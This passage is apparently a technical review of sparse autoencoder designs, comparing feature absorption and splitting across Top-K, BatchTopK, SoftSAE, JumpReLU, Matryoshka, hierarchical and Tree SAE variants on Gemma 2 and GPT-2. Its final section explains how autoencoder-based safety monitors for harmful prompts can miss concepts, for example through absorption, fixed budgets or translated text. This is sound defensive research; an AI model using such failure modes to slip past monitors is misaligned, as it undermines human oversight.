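### Measuring absorption and splitting

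To count cases like "short", Chanin and colleagues first find a letter's main latents. They train a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of a split and add it to the main group. For "L", adding a second latent clearly raised F1, because one latent covered lowercase and the other capitals.

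They then take words whose first letter the classifier identifies correctly but for which no main latent is active. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly in the letter's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. This undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

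Most later comparisons use a revised score from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Instead of testing effects on the model's answer, it measures how much each active latent contributes along the letter's direction:

$$\text{absorption}=\frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}}+C_{\text{main}}}.$$

$C_{\text{main}}$ is the contribution of the main latents, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the total positive contribution of the other latents. If a word's activation has a component of 10 in the letter's direction, and the main latents supply 6 and other latents 3, the word's score is 3/9, or 0.33. The score is 1 if the main latents are all off, and 0 if they account for the whole component.

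The revised score can detect partial absorption and works at every layer. But it counts even tiny contributions from unrelated latents whose directions overlap with the letter's direction. It also gives every word in the model's vocabulary equal weight, although the saving from absorption depends on how often the word occurs. And if another latent qualifies for the main group, the score counts its contribution as splitting instead of absorption.

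### Fixed and variable budgets on Gemma 2 2B

Stępień and colleagues measured these scores for Top-K, BatchTopK, SoftSAE (which predicts a budget for each token) and Matryoshka autoencoders (which train nested dictionaries). Each had 16,384 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The absorption scores were:

| Target budget | Top-K | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
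| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 | 0.110 |

The splitting score is the average number of main latents per letter, so 1 is ideal:

| Target budget | Top-K | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.038 | 2.885 | 2.385 | 1.115 |
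| 40 | 2.154 | 1.808 | 1.346 | 1.038 |
| 80 | 1.231 | 1.038 | 1.000 | 1.154 |
| 160 | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.115 | 1.308 |
| 320 | 1.115 | 1.308 | 1.308 | 1.231 |

Absorption depends heavily on the size of the budget. Raising the budget from 40 to 160 lowers absorption by about 0.2 in Top-K, BatchTopK and SoftSAE. This makes sense because absorption saves an activation, which helps less when the budget already covers most of what a token contains.

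Letting the number of active latents vary between tokens has no consistent effect on absorption in BatchTopK. BatchTopK has more absorption than Top-K at budgets of 20 and 320, less at 40 and 80, and about the same at 160. The adaptive autoencoders used slightly fewer latents than their targets, but correcting for this changes BatchTopK's absorption relative to Top-K by little more than 0.01.

SoftSAE has less absorption than BatchTopK at every budget and less than Top-K at all but the smallest. With a target of 80 active latents per token, its absorption matches what interpolation suggests for Top-K with about 130. But Top-K with 130 would also explain about 90% of the variance, compared with SoftSAE's 87%. Raising a fixed budget could therefore reduce absorption just as much and give a better reconstruction, if more active latents per token are acceptable.

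It is also unclear whether SoftSAE's advantage comes from its variable budget. An active latent saved on one token can be used on another, as in BatchTopK, so the incentive to absorb features is the same. Training with a soft Top-K may matter more, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of the variable budget.

Both adaptive methods split features less than Top-K at budgets up to 80, and more at 160 and 320. The differences at the two larger budgets are tiny. The score averages over 26 letters, so 1.038 instead of 1.000 means one extra latent for one letter. The differences are larger at a budget of 40, where Top-K has 56 main latents in total, BatchTopK has 47 and SoftSAE has 35.

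Splitting may also explain why Top-K's absorption rises between budgets of 20 and 40. At 20, the average letter has three main latents, and their contributions don't count as absorption. At 40 it has only about two, so some of the fragmentation counted as splitting at 20 may be counted as absorption instead. Top-K's lower absorption at 20 is therefore poor evidence that a fixed budget is better at that level.

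Matryoshka autoencoders have by far the least absorption at budgets from 20 to 160. The version here uses a shared threshold, as BatchTopK does, so comparing the two is the closest to a test of nesting alone. Nesting lowers absorption by about 0.21 at budgets of 20 and 40, which is several times the effect of switching from a fixed to a variable budget at 40. At 320, however, Matryoshka has the highest absorption of the four. Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as having a clear advantage over Matryoshka at higher L0, but only the result at 320 supports this, because Matryoshka's score is still far lower at 160.

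Nobody has established how large a difference in absorption must be to be reliable. Chanin left the absorption metric out of the audit of *SAEBench* because it measures one particular failure rather than general quality. The table gives only one result per setting, so the gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 between SoftSAE and BatchTopK could partly reflect chance, even though they are all in the same direction.

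### Does JumpReLU do better?

*SAEBench* compares seven designs, including JumpReLU, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Absorption generally fell as L0 rose. It worsened with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. A larger dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words, and each of these can represent its word's first letter in place of the general latent for that letter.

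The plain ReLU autoencoder had the most absorption, and Matryoshka had the least over the usual range of L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka's general advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, which makes the reversal at 320 less surprising. They describe Matryoshka as qualitatively different from all the other designs, but report no such difference between fixed and variable budgets.

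A later comparison puts JumpReLU and Top-K almost level. The absorption scores in *AbsTopK*, converted so that lower is better, are:

| Language model and layer | Top-K | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

*Time-Aware Feature Selection* (2025) reports very different absorption scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.140 for Top-K and 0.011 for JumpReLU. Its autoencoders were each trained on only 5 million tokens, one-hundredth of the number in *SAEBench*. JumpReLU also had a lower reconstruction error than Top-K, and a plain autoencoder had an absorption score of 0.016 and a much lower reconstruction error than both. Plain autoencoders had the most absorption in *SAEBench*, so the low scores here probably reflect the short training or a larger number of active latents, and are a weak basis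 for preferring JumpReLU.

The best L0 may also differ between concepts. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope autoencoders with a low L0 had first-letter latents that missed many words but were rarely wrong when active. A high L0 had the opposite effect. Averaged over letters, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model. But rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at 30 to 50. A budget that adapts to each token doesn't address this directly, because the same token can contain both a rare concept and a common one.

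### Changing the objective instead

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes feature absorption and splitting to training objectives that treat each token separately. These objectives don't require a concept to use the same latent on different tokens. BatchTopK doesn't encourage this consistency either, because tokens in a batch share only a total number of active latents.

Their remedy is a penalty that adds each latent's L2 norm to that of the latent with the most similar direction. Each norm is calculated over all the tokens in the batch. In Chanin and colleagues' example with 1,000 tokens, separate latents have norms of $\sqrt{250}$ and $\sqrt{50}$, which add up to 22.9. With absorption, the parent's latent has a norm of $\sqrt{200}$. The child's latent has a value of $\sqrt{2}$ on 50 tokens, which gives a norm of 10, so the total is 24.1. Absorption therefore raises this penalty,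 even though it lowers both L0 and the L1 norm.

The penalty also multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity between the two directions, so that unrelated latents don't merge. In the example, the separate latents are perpendicular, so they incur no penalty, while the absorbed pair has a squared similarity of 0.5.

Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty rises with absorption only under a condition on how strong the general concept is relative to the specific one. The condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their trained autoencoders. They had to restrict the penalty to similar latents, because without that restriction absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse.

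On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and budgets from 60 to 120, adding the penalty to BatchTopK reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction. At a budget of 100, it also substantially reduced absorption in Top-K autoencoders, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether the budget is fixed or variable. Matryoshka autoencoders had less absorption and splitting than BatchTopK with the penalty, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

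## What do Matryoshka and hierarchical dictionaries assume?

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by changing the training objective rather than the sparsity rule. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs each activation once, using the whole dictionary. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs it several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts that contain the smaller ones. Other designs make some latents available only when a particular parent latent is active. Both kinds of hierarchy can be combined with a sparsity rule that fixes the number of active latents or one that lets it vary between tokens.

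### Reconstructing with part of the dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a numbered list and choose increasing sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_i}\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

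where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary task for dead latents. (HierarchicalTopK also sums over nested reconstructions, but it ranks latents afresh on every token, whereas here a latent's place in the list is permanent.) For Gemma 2 2B, they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 contribute only to the fifth.

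BatchTopK selects the active latents once over the whole dictionary, and all five reconstructions draw on them. The number of active latents therefore varies between tokens, as in any BatchTopK autoencoder. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, instead train Matryoshka autoencoders with plain Top-K, which gives every token the same number.

Most active latents come from the innermost dictionary. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with 36,864 latents and an average L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents supplied 22 of the 32, while the last 18,432 supplied only 3. A few common latents also dominate ordinary dictionaries. If latent frequencies follow the Zipf distribution that Ayonrinde fitted for GPT-2 small, the most common sixteenth of a dictionary this size would account for about 68% of all activations, almost the same share as here. The more important difference between Matryoshka and ordinary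 dictionaries is what the common latents represent. For example, a Matryoshka latent for "starts with S" is meant to stay active on "short".

### Why the general latent stays on

In the earlier example, a parent concept is present on 250 of 1,000 tokens, and a child concept is present on 50 of those 250. The two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1. Suppose the inner dictionary has room for one latent and the whole dictionary has room for two.

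| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 300 | 250 |
| Squared error, whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, inner dictionary | 50 | 100 |

With separate latents, the inner dictionary misses the child on 50 tokens, which adds 1 unit of error each time. With absorption, the parent's latent is off on those tokens, so the inner dictionary misses both concepts and the error is 2 units per token. Absorption therefore saves 50 activations in either kind of autoencoder, but it adds 50 units of error in a Matryoshka autoencoder and none in an ordinary one.

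Nesting thus discourages absorption without ruling it out. Suppose the parent has strength $m$, and $j$ of the nested dictionaries contain the parent's latent but not the child's. Absorption then adds $jm^2$ to the error on every token where the child is present, so it lowers the total loss only if freeing a latent reduces the loss by more than that. The added error is small when the parent is faint, and it is zero when both latents first appear in the same nested dictionary, because $j$ is then zero.

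Bussmann and colleagues found an example of the intended effect in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still activated on both.

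On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It averaged one main latent per letter, while BatchTopK averaged three. Its latents were also less likely to combine several concepts. A meta-autoencoder, which breaks latents' directions down into common parts, explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's.

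### General, frequent or strong?

The method assumes that a useful dictionary is ordered, with concepts that matter in many texts coming before the concepts that refine them. However, training doesn't specify which concepts are general. The inner dictionary learns whatever most reduces its squared error. For a concept with its own direction, that reduction depends on how often the concept occurs multiplied by the square of its strength.

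A parent is always at least as common as its child, but it may be weaker. In the example, the child could have a strength of 3 while the parent stays at 1. If the one inner latent represents the parent, the inner dictionary has an error of 9 on each of the 50 tokens with the child, or 450 in total. If the latent instead points along the sum of both concepts and activates only on those 50 tokens, the inner dictionary misses the parent on the other 200 tokens, with an error of 1 on each, or 200 in total. The second option has the lower error, so nesting encourages absorption, in which a specific latent includes the parent's direction.

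It is unclear how often this happens in language models. First letters, the usual test case, suit the method well because thousands of words share each one. Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka autoencoders on models trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant concepts in advance. At an L0 of up to 150, the autoencoders represented the board about as well as other designs did, and above that they did slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the decline at high L0 to the small size of the chess model. The autoencoders may have had no advantage at low L0 because the positions of chess pieces don't form much of a hierarchy.

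The exact sizes seem to matter less. Choosing them at random during training gave similar or slightly worse results. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the autoencoder preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but it preserved predictions considerably less well and its latents were considerably harder for an automated judge to interpret.

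### What nesting costs

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Some loss is expected because absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same budget. The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller and mostly disappeared at larger budgets. Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the objective does not ensure that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

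A more serious cost is feature hedging, which affects the inner dictionaries because they are narrow. In the example with equal strengths, an inner dictionary trained alone would give the parent's latent a component of the child about 0.24 times as large as its component of the parent. The whole dictionary pulls against this, because the mixture causes errors on tokens where the parent occurs without the child. If the inner reconstruction has weight $\beta$ and the full one has weight 1, the angle $\theta$ between the parent's latent and the parent's true direction satisfies

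$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{\beta}{2(1+\beta)},$$

ignoring the learned centre. With equal weights, the ratio is 0.12, half of what it was. Lowering $\beta$ reduces it further, but the extra error from absorption is also proportional to $\beta$, so a designer who reduces hedging in this way weakens the protection against absorption.

Hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues, in their work on hedging, looked for a compromise. In a toy model, a well-chosen $\beta$ made the two nearly cancel out. On a real language model, a compound multiplier of about 0.75 on the nested losses gave better sparse probing, less feature splitting and better isolation of individual concepts than either a standard Matryoshka autoencoder or an ordinary one. Chanin and colleagues don't expect any choice of weights to remove both problems completely.

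Reweighting worked less well for Bussmann and colleagues, who found that absorption increased when they made each weight proportional to the number of latents that a dictionary adds. With their five dictionary sizes, this rule gives the innermost reconstruction only a seventeenth of the outermost's weight, whereas the multiplier of 0.75 would leave it about a third if applied once per level. The two results are compatible if a mild reduction in the innermost weight helps but a drastic one removes most of the benefit of nesting.

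### Children that need an active parent

A Matryoshka dictionary has an order but no family tree. Nothing in it records that "Lily" belongs under "female words". Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build such links into the autoencoder. They start from earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second component that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that these second components lie in a small subspace belonging to "dog". Their autoencoder processes an activation in four steps:

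1. A top-level autoencoder keeps the 32 parent latents with the highest scores.
2. For each of these parents, a learned projection maps the activation into that parent's own subspace, which has four or eight dimensions.
3. A small autoencoder inside the subspace keeps one child out of 16 or 64.
4. The reconstruction is the sum of all the parents' and children's contributions.

A child can't be active unless its parent is, because the small autoencoder runs only for active parents. This also saves computation, since most of the small autoencoders don't run on any given token.

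The count is as rigid as in Top-K. With $k$ parents and $c$ children per parent, every token gets

$$k+kc=k(1+c)$$

active latents, which is 64 here. The design adds an assumption of its own, that each concept present has exactly one refinement. This suits breeds of dog, since a dog is usually of one breed, but not a sentence that compares corgis with greyhounds. If no child is relevant, the autoencoder still has to pick one. Muchane and colleagues noticed that such children usually had low values when they applied the method to the vectors Gemma uses to produce its output vocabulary. The values can thus adapt to the token although the count can't.

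Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, adapt the design to find concepts such as "apple" and sub-concepts such as "red apple" in image models. Their version keeps 32 of 4,096 parents and then 16 of each kept parent's 512 children, so the formula gives 544 active latents. The method could add further levels, each of which would multiply the total again. But the embeddings it reconstructs contain only 16 numbers, so a budget of 544 hardly restricts anything. On synthetic pictures of kitchens, most of the expected variants of ingredients matched a discovered sub-concept, but this is little evidence that the budget was suitable. A designer could let the total vary by using BatchTopK for the parents, the children or both.

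On Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed activations considerably better than Top-K, and in one comparison it matched a Top-K autoencoder that needed four times the compute. Part of this advantage probably comes from a larger budget, since both kept 32 top-level latents but the hierarchical one could have up to 64 active latents in total. A child counts as one active latent, just as an ordinary latent does, but it carries less information because picking one of 16 children takes 4 bits, while picking one of 16,384 latents takes 14.

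Muchane and colleagues also report less absorption than in Top-K, and a slower increase as the dictionary grows. Some absorption is still possible because the rule only prevents a child from replacing its own parent. If "starts with S" and "short" are both top-level latents, the second can still absorb the first. In another test, they compared the eight most active latents on the last token of English passages and of their translations. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. The other five language pairs showed similar improvements, which suggests that more of the top-level latents represent a meaning regardless of language.

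### When is one latent the parent of another?

Researchers have usually identified parents after training, by checking whether one latent is active whenever another is. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and define it as

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{tokens where both latents are active}}{\text{tokens where the child is active}}.$$

It is reasonable to require that a parent have high coverage, but they also found high coverage in unrelated pairs. One apparent parent was active on about 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it had perfect coverage of many interpretable latents. By chance it would have covered only about a fifth of those latents' tokens, so it must be correlated with the latents in some way, but that doesn't make them special cases of it.

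Their second example is a less common latent that responds to time words such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were plausible, including one that responded to "Monday". A third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent was also weakly active. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so interference can make unrelated latents look like parent and child.

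The remedy is a second requirement, called the reconstruction condition. Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, and treat the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$S=\min\big(\mathbf{d}^{*\top}\mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf{d}^{*\top}\mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}}\big),$$

where the other two vectors are the latents' decoder directions. Taking the minimum means that both latents must help to reconstruct the concept. The political latent fails because the time latent's direction has little to do with political words.

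This condition isn't enough alone either. A latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did. Coverage presumably excludes the prefix latent, since it needn't be active wherever "Monday" is.

The Tree SAE is designed to satisfy both conditions during training. It arranges latents in levels and assigns each latent below the top to a parent or to the root. It guarantees coverage by setting a child to zero whenever its parent is off. The objective sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, so a parent has to improve the reconstruction on its children's tokens before the children contribute. Training also moves dead children to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

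The sparsity budget is even more rigid than in Top-K. For the comparison on GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues measured how many latents a Matryoshka autoencoder with Top-K used at each level, then rounded these averages and imposed them on every token. These are the figures for $k=32$:

| Level | Latents available | Matryoshka, average active | Tree SAE, budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 20.7 | 21 |
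| 2 | 3,072 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 9,216 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10,752 | 2.8 | 2 |

The Matryoshka autoencoder can use 28 general latents and 4 specific ones on one token, and 15 general and 17 specific ones on another. The Tree SAE can't shift its budget between levels, so it assumes that tokens are alike in how detailed they are as well as in how much they contain.

Despite this, it reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and Top-K. Absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka autoencoders and lower than in Top-K, but its latents were slightly more likely to combine concepts. It did best with small dictionaries. It also had many more pairs that met both conditions, though this is less impressive than it sounds because it was trained to meet them. Even so, some links in its tree failed the reconstruction condition. The fixed structure also left more dead latents than other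 designs, and Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer link between parent and child might help.

### Choosing latents one at a time

All of these designs score every latent at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, instead chooses them in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Starting with the remainder $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, it repeats three steps:

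1. Find the latent whose direction $\mathbf{d}$ has the largest inner product $z$ with $\mathbf{r}$.
2. Add $z\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction.
3. Subtract $z\mathbf{d}$ from $\mathbf{r}$.

The new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used, so a near-duplicate of that latent can explain almost none of it. In the earlier example, a token had scores of 4.0, 3.9 and 3.0, and a budget of two went to a pair of near-duplicates. If the activation consists only of the first and third directions, and the third is perpendicular to both duplicates, matching pursuit takes the first latent. The duplicate's score then drops to zero, so matching pursuit next takes the latent that scored 3.0.

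Each step reduces the squared error by exactly $z^2$, so adding latents never makes the reconstruction worse. The algorithm can therefore stop once the remainder is small enough, which gives each activation its own number of latents without a predictor or a shared budget.

Costa and colleagues tested this rule on a small artificial tree. It had 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each, making 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Every input contained exactly one parent, and 36% of inputs also contained one of its children, so the true average L0 was 1.36. Concept strengths varied around 1.5. The team trained ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders to match the true average L0. Matching pursuit instead stopped when the length of the remainder fell below 0.05 or further steps added no new latents.

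When all the directions were perpendicular, only matching pursuit recovered every concept and its strength. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption even though their average L0 was correct. Matryoshka avoided absorption in some runs, but in those runs its latents for children of the same parent contained negative components of one another. Matching pursuit also succeeded when concepts at the same level had a similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the structure only partly, and at 0.9 every method did badly.

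This is an easy setting for a stopping rule, because the data contain no noise and a correct dictionary can reduce the remainder to zero. If language models' activations contain unstructured noise, as Gao and colleagues suspect, matching pursuit with a low threshold would probably keep adding latents to describe that noise. With a higher threshold, the number of latents would still measure how hard an activation is to reconstruct, as SoftSAE's predicted budget does, and needn't match the number of concepts. Costa and colleagues set the number of steps in advance in their experiments with vision models and a small language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accordingly describe matching pursuit as a kind of Top-K that picks its $k$ latents one at a time.

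The good result on absorption did not carry over to GPT-2 small, where Cao and colleagues set only a maximum number of steps. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs, but it did significantly worse than Top-K on absorption and splitting, and its latents were the hardest to interpret.

A likely explanation is that choosing the best single latent first favours specific latents. Suppose a parent and child are both present at strength 1, and the dictionary has one latent for the parent and another for the sum of the two. The combined latent scores 1.41 and the parent's scores 1, so matching pursuit picks the combined latent. This leaves nothing to explain, so the parent's latent never activates. In the artificial tree, the strengths of parent and child varied independently. By my calculation, a combined latent would have left a remainder above 0.05 about 84% of the time,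 so the algorithm would usually have needed a second latent anyway and absorption would have saved little. When the number of steps is limited, leaving a small remainder adds little error, and absorption becomes worthwhile again.

### Concepts with more than one parent

Muchane and colleagues' design and the Tree SAE both give each child latent a single parent. In one hierarchy that Muchane and colleagues found, "Stanford" is under "Bay Area". But Stanford is also a university, and an article about university rankings may never mention California. If the "Bay Area" latent is off, the "Stanford" latent can't activate, and the autoencoder needs a second "Stanford" latent under a parent for universities. "Canada" would similarly fit under "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

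*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines hierarchy by set inclusion, so one concept is more specific than another if every input that contains the first also contains the second. Under this definition, a concept can have more than one parent. Bussmann and colleagues also found latents with several plausible parents when they drew trees of related latents from dictionaries of different sizes. They kept only the most similar parent for each latent to make the picture readable.

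*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns a graph in which a latent can have several parents. In one example, a child latent was active at 484 positions. Each of its three parents was active at 93% to 98% of those positions, and all three were active together at 91%. Coverage this high could be misleading, as with the time words, but the three parents together identified the child's positions much more specifically than any one parent did, and leaving one out made the prediction worse.

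Matryoshka autoencoders handle several parents more easily, because they only require an order. "Stanford" can come after both "Bay Area" and "university" in the list, and nesting then makes it less likely to absorb either. But the order is coarse. The graph in *When Trees Are Not Enough* was up to eight links deep and its dictionary had only four size levels, so some parents can't have come from an earlier level than their children. In a Matryoshka dictionary, nesting doesn't protect a parent from absorption by a child that joins the list at the same size.

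## Which assumption best serves the detection of safety-relevant features?

AI safety researchers use sparse autoencoders for two kinds of detection. They monitor for concepts that someone has already named, such as a user's intent to cause harm, and they search the latents for problems that nobody has named yet. A monitor has to be right about individual prompts, but a search can succeed with a latent that is often wrong if it gives an investigator a good hint. A sparsity rule may therefore be adequate for searching but too unreliable for monitoring.

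### What a monitor needs

A monitor should catch nearly all harmful prompts, and because such prompts are rare, its false-alarm rate needs to be very low. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flagged prompt in 100 would be harmful. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

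Studies of detection often report a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a harmful prompt scores below 1% of harmless prompts on average, or 10,000 out of every million.

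Long texts make false alarms more likely. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will be active somewhere in 63% of harmless texts of 10,000 tokens. The real figure would be lower because errors cluster when latents stay active for many tokens in a row, as they often do. Long texts may also cause misses if later activations contain more concepts, since a faint concept then competes with more of them.

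A very rare concept might have no latent at all. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. A latent for a concept that appears once in 20 million tokens would therefore count as dead more than half the time, and training would then push it towards reconstructing something else.

### How each rule can miss a concept

In the earlier three-token example, token C had scores of 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.3. Suppose the score of 2.0 belongs to a latent for dangerous requests, and the three higher scores belong to latents for the harmless story around the request. Top-K with a budget of two drops the dangerous-request latent because three others outscore it. BatchTopK with the same average budget also drops it, because 2.0 is below the cutoff that all latents share. JumpReLU keeps it if the latent's own threshold is 1.5.

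A separate threshold for each latent lets a designer make the autoencoder more sensitive to one concept without activating hundreds of other latents. But the example overstates JumpReLU's advantage, because BatchTopK would also keep the score of 2.0 if it had as many active latents in total.

A monitor can also avoid this kind of miss by reading the latent's pre-activation, before the sparsity rule applies. Someone watching for dangerous requests could set an alarm at 1.5 on that latent, whichever rule the autoencoder used. When the concept is known, the sparsity rule matters mainly because it affects what the latents learn during training.

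Feature absorption is harder to work around. Suppose a latent's concept is present on 200 tokens, but the latent stays off on 40 of them because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Its recall (the share of positive cases it detects) is 160/200, or 0.8. Every token on which it activates may be a correct example, so inspecting those tokens won't reveal the problem. The 40 misses all belong to particular subtypes of the concept, on which the latent's recall is zero.

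Lowering the alarm threshold may not recover these misses, because the encoder of an absorbed latent has learned to give low scores on exactly those tokens. The monitor also has to read the more specific latent, so the researcher has to know that this latent exists. A researcher with labelled examples of every subtype could find it, but could also use those examples to train a classifier without an autoencoder.

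A budget that is too small also causes false alarms through hedging. A latent for chemical weapons that had mixed in some of the direction for ordinary chemistry might respond to homework questions. Predicting a budget for each token, as SoftSAE does, fixes neither these false alarms nor the failure to detect faint concepts. Its predictor is trained on reconstruction error, which doesn't reward giving a token an extra latent because a faint concept there is dangerous. The other rules have the same limitation, since they all weight a concept by how much it contributes to the activation.

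### Do latents make better detectors than raw activations?

The obvious alternative to a latent is a linear probe trained directly on the language model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or one sentence logically follows from another. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU autoencoders and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Top-K autoencoders.

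Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents would help someone who already had other probing methods. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation on the last token differed most between the two classes. They trained the competing probes on raw activations, using five standard methods that ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks. They then chose the best method for each task on validation data, with and without the latents as an option, and compared the results on test data.

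| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | 8 tasks, some translated | Often worse |

(Validation data would have been misleading in the last two conditions, so there they compared a single probe on latents with logistic regression on raw activations.)

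In one of the translated tasks, a latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French text its AUROC was only 0.64, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. A monitor that relied on a latent like this would miss the same request in another language.

Using only the last token could put latents at a disadvantage if the concept appears earlier in the text. In a test on 60 tasks, taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised the latents' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw-activation probes still used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let those probes combine tokens, using learned attention weights, the latents' share fell to 8.7%.

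Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of sparsity rule made little difference. They tested eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, including plain ReLU, Top-K, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, using the best L0 for each. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, accordingly lists as its first key takeaway that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

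On Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary size mattered relatively little. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that sparse probing performance peaks near an L0 of 200.

These tests don't closely match real monitoring. The rarest class made up 5% of examples, compared with 0.01% in the million-prompt scenario, and AUROC doesn't show how a detector performs at a very low false-alarm rate. There is no obvious reason why latents would do better under those conditions, but the study doesn't rule that out.

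### Harmful intent in user prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison, testing how well probes detect harmful user requests, including prompts that contain a jailbreak (wording meant to make the model ignore its restrictions). They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a linear probe on the whole activation, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

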